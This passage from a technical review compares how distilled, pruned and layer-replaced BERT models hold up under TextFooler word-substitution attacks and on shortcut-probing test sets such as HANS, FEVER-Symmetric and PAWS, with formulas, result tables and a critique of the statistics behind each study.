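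Truncation with fine-tuning is the control without a teacher. It trains only on the correct labels and loses 3.7 points. Pure distillation, which trains only on the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 10, recovers 1.8 of those points, and PKD recovers 2.0. If PKD is more fragile than its teacher, distillation is probably not the cause, because a model of the same size does worse without it.

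One possible reason is that the teacher's probabilities are softer targets than the correct labels. With the invented scores of 6, 3 and 0 used earlier, a temperature of 10 gives the labels 44%, 32% and 24%, while training on the correct label alone gives it 100%. Softer targets can help even without a teacher. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* tested models trained on labels that move a little probability from the right answer to the others. Attacks on these models usually had to change a larger share of the words in confidently classified texts. Distillation at a high temperature differs from this method because it also teaches the student to match the teacher's raw scores.

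### Replacing the layers one by one

BERT-of-Theseus is the only six-layer model that matches the teacher under attack. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-of-Theseus*, named the method after the ship whose planks are replaced one at a time. It divides BERT's 12 layers into six pairs and assigns a single new layer to each pair. For every training batch, a random draw decides at each position whether the text passes through the old pair or the new layer:

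$$y_{i+1}=r_{i+1}\,\text{new}_{i+1}(y_i)+(1-r_{i+1})\,\text{old}_{i+1}(y_i),\qquad r_{i+1}\sim\text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Here $y_i$ is the input to position $i+1$, and $r_{i+1}$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Training updates only the new layers, while the old layers, the word embeddings and the output layer stay frozen. The loss is the cross-entropy with the correct labels and has no term that rewards a new layer for imitating the pair it replaces. The new layer still learns to do a similar job, because its output has to be usable by the remaining old layers.

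The replacement probability rises with the number of training steps $n$:

$$p=\min(1,\;b+kn)$$

In the 2021 experiments, $b$ was 0.5 and $k$ was 0.00002, so an average of three old pairs were out of use at the start. All six were out of use after 25,000 batches, or about eight passes through the training data. From then on, the six new layers trained together as an ordinary small BERT.

The method also works well on clean data. In 2020, Xu and colleagues measured an average GLUE score of 81.2 for the Theseus model, compared with 82.5 for BERT-base and 79.2 for PKD. They suggested that randomly mixing old and new layers acts as a regulariser, much like dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. This could also explain the robustness, but neither study varied the mixing and then attacked the resulting models. The frozen embeddings are another possible explanation,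 because ordinary fine-tuning can move the vectors of two synonyms apart.

Overconfidence, which can disrupt the attack's search, can't account for much of the difference between the Theseus model and the other students. Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a second Theseus model with a distillation loss in place of the correct labels. Its probabilities were much closer to the teacher's, but its after-attack accuracy (8.0%) and query count (88.7) were almost the same as the first model's. The second model also shares its starting layers and its kind of loss with pure distillation, which kept only 6.2% accuracy, so the advantage probably comes from the replacement procedure itself.

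### Head pruning and the overfitting explanation

The pruned model keeps all 12 layers and loses 45% of its attention heads, the 144 units that compute attention in parallel (12 per layer). The method comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They multiply the output of each head by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is on, and measure how sensitive the loss is to that switch:

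$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Pruning removes the attention heads with the lowest scores first, without retraining the model afterwards. On MNLI, Michel and colleagues could remove 40% of BERT's heads with no noticeable loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. They estimate that attention holds about a third of the parameters, so removing 45% of the heads shrinks the model by only about 15%, much less than halving the depth does.

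Pruning lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 80.9% but raised after-attack accuracy from 8.1% to 9.1%. Xu and colleagues then trained the pruned model further in two ways. Fine-tuning on the correct labels raised clean accuracy to 83.2% but lowered after-attack accuracy to 7.2%, and the query count fell from 90.5 to 83.2. Training with a distillation loss raised clean accuracy to 84.2%, with after-attack accuracy at 8.3% and the query count unchanged.

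Their explanation is that pruning regularises the model and renewed fine-tuning makes it overfit again. Overfitting normally means doing worse on new data, but here fine-tuning improved accuracy on new data by 2.3 points. Overfitting would have to mean something narrower, such as fitting the correct labels so closely that small changes to a text have large effects. The distillation result is compatible with that, since further training on the same task did less damage when the targets were soft.

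The best support for the narrower version comes from an experiment without compression. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, stopped BERT's training loss $J$ from approaching zero by minimising

$$\tilde{J}=|J-c|+c$$

instead. Whenever the loss falls below the chosen level $c$, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 10.8% to 34.9% on SST-2 and from 5.3% to 27.9% on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Clean accuracy rose slightly on both.

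Part of this gain may be an illusion, because keeping the loss above a floor also limits the model's confidence, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the attack on recalibrated probabilities. But when Raina and colleagues made a film-review classifier extremely underconfident, its accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 17.8% to 21.0%, far less than the gain from either overconfidence or flooding.

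Other evidence fits the overfitting explanation less well. Liu and colleagues also tracked robustness during training on SST-2. By epoch 5, flooding had reached about the level that ordinary fine-tuning reached only at the end of its ten epochs. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning was still gaining robustness late in training, when overfitting should have been reducing it. The Theseus model is also a counterexample, since it trains on the correct labels throughout and still matches the teacher.

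*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) describes a broader test of ten pairs of published models, where one model in each pair was fine-tuned from the other. Across six attacks and four datasets, all eight pairs with BERT's architecture lost robustness, by 16.84% on average. The two pairs based on Electra, which has a different pretraining task, gained some robustness. Further fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken BERT models, but anyone who attributes this to overfitting alone would also have to explain why the Electra models didn't weaken.

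Fine-tuning the *unpruned* teacher again for the same number of steps would have been a useful and simple control. If its after-attack accuracy also fell to about 7%, pruning would not be the cause of the loss. The same control matters for the truncated model, which starts from fine-tuned layers and is then fine-tuned again on the correct labels. Some of its 3.7-point loss may come from this second round of fine-tuning rather than from the missing layers.

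### Loyalty to the teacher

Xu and colleagues also measured how closely each compressed model reproduces the teacher's behaviour, which they call loyalty. A company may test the full-size model thoroughly and then deploy a compressed one, and the tests are only informative if the two behave alike. Label loyalty is the share of the $N$ test items on which they predict the same label, whether or not that label is correct:

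$$L_{\text{label}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{teacher}}=\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{student}}\right]$$

Probability loyalty compares the full probability distributions, $P$ for the teacher and $Q$ for the student, through their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$L_{\text{prob}}=1-\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

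Suppose the teacher assigns the three labels probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the student assigns them 70%, 25% and 5%. They choose the same label, but their probability loyalty, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is only 78%. If the teacher instead assigns 51%, 49% and 0% and the student 49%, 51% and 0%, they choose different labels but their probability loyalty is 98%.

| Model | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty | After-attack accuracy |
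|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation with fine-tuning | 87.7% | 84.9% | 4.4% |
| Head pruning | 87.8% | 85.5% | 9.1% |
| Head pruning, then fine-tuning | 89.1% | 85.5% | 7.2% |
| Head pruning, then distillation | 93.3% | 93.0% | 8.3% |
| Pure distillation | 89.2% | 89.5% | 6.2% |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 88.1% | 82.5% | 8.3% |
| BERT-of-Theseus with distillation loss | 91.2% | 91.4% | 8.0% |

The first two models have nearly equal loyalty, but the second is twice as accurate under attack. Among the six-layer models in the main comparison, Theseus is the most robust and has the lowest probability loyalty, while pure distillation has the highest. Post-training quantization is a more extreme case, with the lowest probability loyalty of all nine versions (80.8%) and an after-attack accuracy of 40.2%.

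Imitating a teacher and resisting an attack are therefore different but somewhat related properties. A perfect copy would have exactly the teacher's robustness, and the two models in the table with loyalty above 90% come within 0.2 points of it. Less loyal models can be either more or less robust than the teacher. Xu and colleagues measured loyalty on ordinary test items, so it doesn't directly show how closely a model imitates its teacher on altered text.

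A model can have high label loyalty without having learned from the teacher, because two models that are good at the same task will agree on most items. The version with quantization-aware training was trained without the teacher's outputs, yet it agreed with the teacher on 89.7% of labels, more than any six-layer model in the main comparison.

*A Survey on Model Compression and Acceleration for Pretrained Language Models* (Xu and McAuley, 2023) lists loyalty alongside fidelity, a similar measure from *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). Image classifiers in the 2021 study often failed to reproduce their teachers' predictions even when they had enough capacity. Two later results, neither about attacks, disagree on how much fidelity matters for ordinary accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically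 insignificant correlation between a student language model's agreement with its teacher and its performance on reasoning tasks. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation when training data are scarce, in experiments where teacher and student share an architecture.

### Small differences and a second dataset

All the after-attack accuracies compared in this section, except the one for post-training quantization, lie between 4.4% and 9.1%. Xu and colleagues give a spread of 0.1 or 0.2 points over three runs, but this does not cover the choice of test items, and they do not report how many items they attacked. The difference between two models near 7% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points with 1,000 items, or about 0.4 with the full development set of nearly 10,000. The truncated model's deficit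 is large compared with either error. The four distilled students lie within 0.8 points of each other, so their order could be due to chance, and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between distillation before and after fine-tuning.

The query counts give some further support. The attack uses about 13 queries per item on the original text and the deletions. That leaves about 77 for trying synonyms on the teacher and on Theseus, 67 to 69 on the distilled students, and 65 on the truncated model.

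A bigger concern is that the attack can change an item's correct answer. Jin and colleagues had people check SNLI pairs and found that this happened in 15% of them. If the rate is the same on MNLI, about 11 of the 76 answers that the attack flips per 100 items were right after the change, which is more than the largest difference between any two models. This would distort the comparison if some models notice real changes of meaning more often than others.

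As a check, Xu and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on SST-2.

| Model | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.0% | 7.5% | 81.2 |
| Distillation (6 layers) | 91.5% | 7.2% | 80.3 |
| Head pruning | 90.4% | 8.1% | 81.0 |

Head pruning again scores slightly higher than the teacher, but the difference could be chance. The distilled model is now only 0.3 points behind the teacher, whereas in Guo and colleagues' test PKD kept only half as much accuracy as BERT on the same task. The two groups used different distillation methods, and their attacks may also have had different settings. Ordinary BERT on SST-2 kept 7.5% accuracy after 81 queries in Xu and colleagues' test, 10.8% after 112 in Liu and colleagues' and 12.4% after 169 in Guo and colleagues', so after-attack accuracies from different studies are not comparable even when the model,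 dataset and attack have the same names. Xu and colleagues used only TextFooler and did not attack the truncated or Theseus models on SST-2, so the widest gap between models of equal size was measured only on MNLI and with one attack.

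## Distillation methods compared on a shared adversarial test set

Xu and colleagues found that four compressed models of the same size differed in robustness. In *How to Select One Among All?*, Li, Rashid and colleagues (2021) compared more ways of training a student while holding its size fixed. In one set of experiments, the teacher was BERT-base and the students had DistilBERT's architecture. In the other, the teacher was RoBERTa-large, with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, and the students had the six layers and 82 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa. Some students in the clean-data tests started from the teacher's own layers, but every student in the adversarial test started from DistilBERT or DistilRoBERTa.

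Three of the training methods matter most here: MATE-KD, Annealing-KD and a combination of the two, ComKD, which Li and colleagues introduced.

### MATE-KD: training on texts where student and teacher disagree

*MATE-KD* (Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh, 2021) added a third network to distillation, a generator that rewrites the training texts. The generator is a pretrained masked language model, and training alternates between improving it and improving the student.

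1. Mask each token of a training text $X$ with a probability of 30%, and let the generator fill the gaps. The result is an altered text $X'$.
2. In the maximization step, show $X'$ to both teacher and student, and adjust the generator's weights $\phi$ so that their answers move further apart:

$$\max_\phi\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(X')\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}(X')\big)$$

3. In the minimization step, adjust the student's weights $\theta$ to bring the answers together again, on the original and the altered text:

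$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac13 H\big(y,p^{\text{student}}(X)\big)+\tfrac13\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(X)+\tfrac13 D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(X')\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}(X')\big)$$

Picking a word is a discrete choice with no gradient, so the maximization step uses the gradient of a smooth approximation to it.

MATE-KD's generator can change a text's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, it turned "a surprisingly faithful remake" into "a surprisingly terrible remake". Ordinary adversarial training would have to discard this text or relabel it by hand, but MATE-KD takes the target from the teacher, so the student can learn which changes should alter its answer and which should not. Guo and colleagues' attempt to distil robustness relied on adversarial examples made against BERT. MATE-KD avoids this weakness because its generator keeps adapting to the current student.

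Training the generator adversarially accounts for only part of the method's gain in accuracy. With RoBERTa-large as the teacher, ordinary distillation gave 84.1% clean accuracy on MNLI. Adding a generator that was not trained to make the teacher and student disagree raised this to 85.3%, and training it to do so raised it to 85.8%. The split was more even on SST-2, where accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and then 94.1%. Rashid and colleagues ran this comparison only on clean data, so it doesn't show whether training the generator matters more under attack. *CILDA* (2022) later extended this training so that the generator also produces texts on which the two models' intermediate layers differ.

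### Annealing-KD and the combined method

Annealing-KD addresses the capacity gap: a better, larger teacher can produce a worse student once the difference in size becomes too great. Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Annealing Knowledge Distillation*, start the student on a weakened version of the teacher's scores $z$ and strengthen them step by step. In the first stage, the loss is

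$$\big\lVert z^{\text{student}}(X)-\Phi(T)\,z^{\text{teacher}}(X)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \Phi(T)=1-\frac{T-1}{\tau_{\max}}$$

where $T$ falls from $\tau_{\max}$ to 1. With $\tau_{\max}=10$, the factor $\Phi$ rises from 0.1 to 1. For the invented teacher scores of 6, 3 and 0 used earlier, the first targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which give the same nearly even probabilities as a temperature of 10. When the factor reaches 0.5, the probabilities are 79%, 18% and 4%, and at the end they are the teacher's own. In the second stage, the student trains only on the correct labels.

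It is not obvious why this should help with limited capacity. Multiplying every score by 0.1 doesn't make the teacher's function any simpler, and a student that can fit the small scores could fit the large ones by scaling up its output layer. Jafari and colleagues argue that this makes training easier, because each stage gives the next a better starting point and the loss is flatter early on. Later papers refine the idea. *Continuation KD* (2022) ignores differences between student and teacher that are smaller than a margin, and *Dynamic Temperature Scheduler for Knowledge Distillation* (Islam, Ahad and colleagues, 2025) sets the temperature during training by the gap between the two models' losses.

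ComKD applies the annealed targets to MATE-KD's altered texts. The maximization step is

$$\max_\phi\;\big\lVert z^{\text{teacher}}(X')-z^{\text{student}}(X')\big\rVert^2$$

and in the first phase the minimization step is

$$\min_\theta\;\big\lVert t\,z^{\text{teacher}}(X')-z^{\text{student}}(X')\big\rVert^2+\big\lVert t\,z^{\text{teacher}}(X)-z^{\text{student}}(X)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ rises from 0.1 to 1 over the first ten epochs and then stays at 1. In the second phase, the student trains for ten epochs on the original texts and their correct labels, without the teacher or the generator.

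In the early epochs, the student is learning to produce scores a tenth the size of the teacher's, but the maximization step compares those scores with the teacher's full scores. The generator can therefore increase the difference just by writing texts on which the teacher is very confident, whether or not the student gets them wrong.

### How the pooled test set is built

Li and colleagues wanted to test every model on the same adversarial examples, but if all the examples came from one model, that model would be at a disadvantage. Their procedure uses the development data of seven GLUE tasks.

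1. Run TextFooler directly against each model in the comparison, replacing at most 15% of the words in a text.
2. Give the attacked model the original and the altered text, and compute the cosine similarity between its two hidden states for the marker token at the start. Keep the altered text only if the similarity is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.99.
3. Rank the remaining texts and keep the top 1,000 per model for the three large tasks, or the top 200 for the four small ones.
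4. Merge the lists, and test every model on all of them.

The BERT comparison included six models, so the MNLI part of its test set has 6,000 items. The RoBERTa comparison included five models and 5,000 items. Because the two test sets are different, scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other.

BERT-base classifies 89.8% of the pooled MNLI items correctly, compared with 8.1% when Xu and colleagues attacked it directly. The pooled score should be much higher, since most of the pooled items targeted other models.

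That can't account for all of the difference, though. If every item had fooled the model it was made against, each model would get its own 1,000 items wrong and score at most 83.3% (5,000 of 6,000). All six models score between 87.3% and 91.7%. BERT-base gets about 612 items wrong, so at least 388 of the 1,000 items made against it did not fool it. It also scores higher on this test set than on ordinary MNLI data, where its accuracy is 84.6%.

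The ranking in step 3 may be responsible. BERT derives its label from the hidden state of the marker token, so altered texts that leave this state almost unchanged are the least likely to have changed the label. Selecting the most similar texts therefore favours failed attacks unless something else removes them. The 15% limit on changed words also makes failures more common. Guo and colleagues' unrestricted attack on SST-2 changed more than 15% of the words on average to fool BERT but slightly less to fool the students, so the limit would block more of the attacks on BERT. TextFooler also normally attacks only texts that a model classifies correctly, which would leave out many of the hardest items.

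The pooled score therefore measures accuracy on lightly edited text, some of it adversarial, rather than resistance to an attacker who can query the model. The comparison is still reasonably fair because the test set has the same number of items from each model. Separate scores for the examples from each model would have shown how much of each total came from successful attacks.

### Students of BERT-base

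The averages in this table weight the seven tasks equally. The fourth column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. ALP-KD, a method related to PKD, trains each student layer on a weighted mixture of the teacher's layers.

| Model | Clean GLUE average | Pooled average | Pooled average without CoLA | Pooled MNLI |
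|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (teacher) | 80.3 | 80.2 | 87.0 | 89.8% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned only | 77.3 | 75.9 | 84.5 | 87.3% |
| ALP-KD | 78.7 | 77.0 | 85.3 | 89.4% |
| Annealing-KD | 79.3 | 78.4 | 87.2 | 90.6% |
| MATE-KD | 80.5 | 79.2 | 86.5 | 91.7% |
| ComKD | 80.7 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 90.9% |

DistilBERT with ordinary fine-tuning scores 4.3 points below the teacher, while ComKD scores only 0.3 below. Both models have 66 million parameters and start from the same weights, so most of the 4.3-point deficit on this test comes from training rather than size.

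MATE-KD and ComKD scored higher than the teacher, BERT-base, on some tasks in the pooled test but not on average, although Li and colleagues write in one passage that both scored higher on the test. ComKD is ahead of BERT-base on five of the seven tasks, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and behind by 1.0 point on QNLI and 2.9 on QQP, the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. MATE-KD is ahead on two tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that the distilled models are less robust than the teacher. Both students do have higher averages than the teacher on clean data.

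Li and colleagues also conclude that data augmentation, as in MATE-KD, gives more robustness than a changed training scheme, as in Annealing-KD. This conclusion depends almost entirely on CoLA, where MATE-KD scores 35.5, ComKD 39.7 and Annealing-KD 25.8. CoLA is poorly suited to a synonym attack because a replacement can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, which changes the correct answer. Its score is also a correlation coefficient, which varies far more between models than accuracy does. Without CoLA, Annealing-KD has the highest average of the six models, including the teacher.

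That lead is no more reliable, since it comes mainly from a score of 81.2% on RTE, a small entailment task on which the teacher gets 74.5%. RTE's development set has only 277 sentence pairs, so the 1,200 pooled items must include many versions of the same pairs. Weighting each task by its number of items, and again leaving out CoLA, gives averages of 88.2 for Annealing-KD, 88.4 for MATE-KD and 88.5 for ComKD, compared with 86.2 for DistilBERT and 89.3 for the teacher. All three methods clearly improve on fine-tuning alone, but the results don't establish an order among them.

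Research on clean accuracy doesn't settle how the methods rank either. *Distiller* (2021) systematically varied the parts of the distillation procedure and found that the way a student learns from the teacher's intermediate layers mattered most, while augmentation mainly helped with small datasets or small students. ALP-KD, the only distilled student in the pooled test that learns from intermediate layers, has the lowest average of the four.

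The students also trained for different lengths of time. Li and colleagues kept the published settings for the existing methods and tuned ComKD by hand. Rashid and colleagues had trained MATE-KD for 30 epochs, but ComKD trained for 40 on MNLI, 110 on CoLA and 210 on RTE. ComKD's lead of 0.7 points over MATE-KD in the pooled average comes mostly from CoLA, where ComKD trained more than three times as long. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) cites earlier work showing that duration and other training details can affect results more than the choice of distillation method.

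Li and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of ordinary distillation, but the pooled test does not include it. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the 4.0-point difference between DistilBERT and ComKD comes from having a teacher at all, and how much comes from the generated texts or the annealing.

### Scores near chance on MNLI

In the RoBERTa comparison, all five models score between 36.6% and 37.5% on the pooled MNLI items, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. The same models get 82 to 90% of ordinary MNLI items right. They also score above 90% on pooled QNLI items, which Li and colleagues produced in the same way, so a stronger attack is unlikely to explain the low MNLI scores.

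The paper does not explain these scores. Its error analysis discusses five of the items and tests the effect of punctuation, but adding or removing full stops changes every model's score by less than one point.

A mix-up of labels would explain them well. Li and colleagues took RoBERTa-large from the software company Hugging Face. A user quoted in Lightrun's *label list in MNLI dataset* found that the company's library lists the MNLI labels in the order contradiction, entailment, neutral. For RoBERTa models, the library's code swaps the second and third labels to match the order used by the pretrained model. Until May 2020, the library made this swap when it prepared the data but still gave other programs the original order. *Fix two bugs* (Zhangyx, 2020) corrected the inconsistency. If Li and colleagues stored the labels in one order and scored the answers in the other, entailment and neutral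 would have been swapped.

The size of the scores is consistent with a swap of the entailment and neutral labels. Suppose the three labels are equally common and a model is really right on 90% of the items with each label. The contradiction items contribute 30 points. Entailment and neutral items count as correct only when the model confuses the two, which adds at most 6.7 points, so the measured accuracy is between 30% and 36.7%. One published item is also consistent with a swap. Its first sentence calls something a pretty good newspaper, and its second adds that the comics section is the writer's favourite. The first sentence doesn't mention comics, so the answer should be neutral, as all five models predicted, but the listed label is entailment. The BERT models, to which the swap doesn't apply, have normal scores.

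This is a conjecture, and checking it would require the original test files. If it is correct, the differences between the RoBERTa models on MNLI are not evidence about robustness, and ComKD's lead over the other students is limited to two tasks instead of three.

### Students of RoBERTa-large

The last column shows accuracy on HANS, a set of entailment items on which relying on word overlap gives wrong answers. HANS has two labels, so random guessing gives 50%.

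| Model | Clean GLUE average | Pooled average | Pooled average without MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (teacher) | 85.3 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 78.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa, fine-tuned only | 79.5 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 58.6% |
| Annealing-KD | 81.4 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 61.2% |
| MATE-KD | 82.7 | 67.1 | 72.2 | 63.6% |
| ComKD | 83.9 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 68.6% |

On the adversarial test set, even the better training methods leave most of the accuracy gap between student and teacher. ComKD recovers 4.4 of the 5.8 points between DistilRoBERTa and RoBERTa-large on clean data, but only 1.7 of 4.9 on the pooled test. The result is similar without the doubtful MNLI scores, with ComKD recovering 1.8 of 5.7 points. Clean accuracy therefore overstates how closely this student matches its teacher on altered text.

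On HANS, ComKD closes about half of a nearly 20-point gap. Its lead over MATE-KD there is less certain than it appears in the table, because Rashid and colleagues measured 66.6% for MATE-KD with the same teacher and the same kind of student, three points more than Li and colleagues did. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, ComKD's accuracy is 35.2%, barely above DistilRoBERTa's 34.8% and below MATE-KD's 38.3% and the teacher's 43.3%.

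RoBERTa-large has more than four times as many parameters as its students, while BERT-base has less than twice as many as its students. This difference in relative size may explain the larger remaining gap, but the two comparisons also differ in their test sets and in how the models were pretrained. Distilling DistilRoBERTa from RoBERTa-base, the 12-layer version, and testing it on the same items would have shown whether a smaller teacher leaves a smaller gap.

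## Distilled and pruned models on test sets where shortcuts fail

Most of the results so far come from TextFooler. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021; final version 2023) instead used fixed out-of-distribution test sets for three tasks to test whether distilled and pruned BERT models rely more on shortcuts than the original does. They then proposed a training method to recover the robustness lost in compression. The abstract of an earlier version, *What do Compressed Large Language Models Forget?*, calls the test sets adversarial, but none of the three comes from an attack on the models tested.

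### HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS

HANS tests whether models trained on MNLI rely on word overlap to predict entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the MNLI training pairs whose second sentence uses only words from the first, and found 2,158 labelled entailment and 261 with another label. In 133 of those 261, a negation appears only in the first sentence, so a model could handle them with another shortcut. HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. Word overlap gives the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment, and a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

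FEVER is a fact-checking task in which a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier on the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy without any evidence, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three labels. The people who wrote the false claims often used phrases such as "did not", and 83% of the times that phrase appears in the training claims, the claim is a refuted one. To build FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues took existing claim-evidence pairs and wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence for each. The claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" appears once with evidence that he is English and once with altered evidence that he is American. The claim that he is an American actor appears with the same two pieces of evidence. Because every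 claim is supported once and refuted once, a model that sees only the claim can't do better than guessing.

PAWS tests models trained on QQP's question pairs. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 QQP pairs with exactly the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases. To get more non-paraphrases with high word overlap, they swapped words within sentences and had five people judge each result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" share every word but differ in meaning. One part of PAWS comes from QQP questions and another from Wikipedia. *A Win-win Deal* lists 28.2% of the question pairs and 44.2% of the Wikipedia pairs in the evaluation data as paraphrases, so a model that labels every high-overlap pair a paraphrase would get those accuracies.

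TextFooler searches for a change of wording that keeps the correct answer the same but changes the model's answer, so it exposes too much sensitivity to wording. Models fail on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS for nearly the opposite reason, because they respond too little to small differences that determine the correct answer. A classifier that always answered "entailment" would be immune to TextFooler but would score only 50% on HANS. Overconfidence can disrupt TextFooler's search, but it can't inflate scores on these test sets because their examples are fixed.

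### What the compressed models lose

Du and colleagues fine-tuned every model for five epochs with the same settings and averaged the results of three runs. The distilled models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, have six layers each. The pruned models come from iterative magnitude pruning during fine-tuning. Two other six-layer models, made without distillation, serve as controls. The first row of the table shows the score of a model that relies only on the shortcut. Paired figures are for the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, and for the Wikipedia and QQP parts of PAWS.

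| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut alone | | 50 | | 44.2, 28.2 | | about 50 |
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 90.9 | 48.9, 34.7 | 86.2 | 58.9, 64.5 |
| 20% sparsity | 84.4 | 55.5 | 90.7 | 47.2, 33.5 | 86.5 | 57.0, 64.6 |
| 40% sparsity | 84.0 | 54.7 | 90.5 | 46.6, 32.4 | 86.4 | 57.2, 64.0 |
| 60% sparsity | 83.4 | 52.8 | 90.2 | 45.9, 31.8 | 86.3 | 56.9, 63.3 |
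| 70% sparsity | 81.8 | 52.2 | 89.5 | 45.4, 30.7 | 85.9 | 56.6, 63.3 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 89.9 | 48.1, 34.6 | 84.5 | 51.9, 60.4 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 46.8, 31.0 | 84.2 | 53.4, 60.7 |
| Truncated, 6 layers | 80.8 | 51.6 | 90.0 | 46.0, 32.4 | 84.4 | 52.6, 60.4 |
| Pretrained, 6 layers | 81.6 | 52.2 | 90.0 | 46.4, 33.9 | 85.8 | 54.7, 62.6 |

DistilBERT scores 1.9 points lower than BERT-base on MNLI but 8.6 points lower on HANS (51.2% against 59.8%). Relying on the shortcut alone gives 50% on HANS, so DistilBERT loses nearly all of BERT-base's 9.8-point margin over it. If both models get almost every true entailment right, BERT-base recognises about a fifth of the non-entailments and DistilBERT 2 to 4%. Pruning at 40% sparsity lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on MNLI but 5.1 on HANS, about half of that margin.

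The effects are smaller on the other tasks. On FEVER-Symmetric, DistilBERT loses 7.0 and 4.1 points, compared with 1.7 on ordinary FEVER data, while the model with 40% sparsity loses 1.7 and 0.5. On PAWS, DistilBERT is within a point of BERT-base, but BERT-base scores only 5 to 7 points above what the shortcut gives, so compression has little room to lower the score.

Du and colleagues also removed 28 of BERT-base's 144 attention heads, choosing the least important by Michel and colleagues' sensitivity score. The removed heads hold only about 5% of the model's parameters. The three resulting models keep 84.0 to 84.2% accuracy on MNLI but score 53.7 to 55.5% on HANS, 4 to 6 points below the full model. When Xu and colleagues removed 45% of the heads, accuracy under TextFooler rose slightly, so a gain on one kind of test doesn't carry over to the other. However, *A Win-win Deal* found some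 pruned models that outscore the full BERT on HANS and PAWS.

HANS scores vary a lot between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the output layer. The models all scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on MNLI. But they scored anywhere from 5 to 55% on the HANS pairs where the second sentence uses only words from the first, though not as a continuous part of it, and doesn't follow from it. These pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so they alone can change the overall score by about eight points.

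Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured a standard deviation of 1.5 points in overall HANS accuracy over ten runs of BERT-base. They traced most of this instability to correlated items. Predictions on pairs from the same template tend to change together between runs, so the 30,000 pairs carry much less information than 30,000 independent pairs would. With their figure, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the losses of 5.1 and 8.6 points are much larger than that.

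However, all the comparisons use the same baseline, Du and colleagues' BERT-base. It scores three points higher on the whole of HANS than the average of McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 models, which is about 57%. This may be because Du and colleagues trained for five epochs instead of three. If part of the difference is due to chance, every loss on HANS in the table is too large by the same amount. A baseline that was high by chance would produce a drop like the one between no pruning and 20% sparsity (4.3 points), followed by a much smaller one like that between 20 and 40% (0.8 points).

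### The relative bias ratio

To compare models with different clean accuracies, Du and colleagues compute the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses on the out-of-distribution set, and divide this by the same share for BERT-base:

$$\Delta=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{OOD}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},\qquad F_{\text{bias}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{compressed}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT-base}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the compressed model loses a larger share than BERT-base. For the model with 40% sparsity on MNLI and HANS,

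$$F_{\text{bias}}=\frac{(84.0-54.7)/84.0}{(84.2-59.8)/84.2}=\frac{0.3488}{0.2898}=1.204$$

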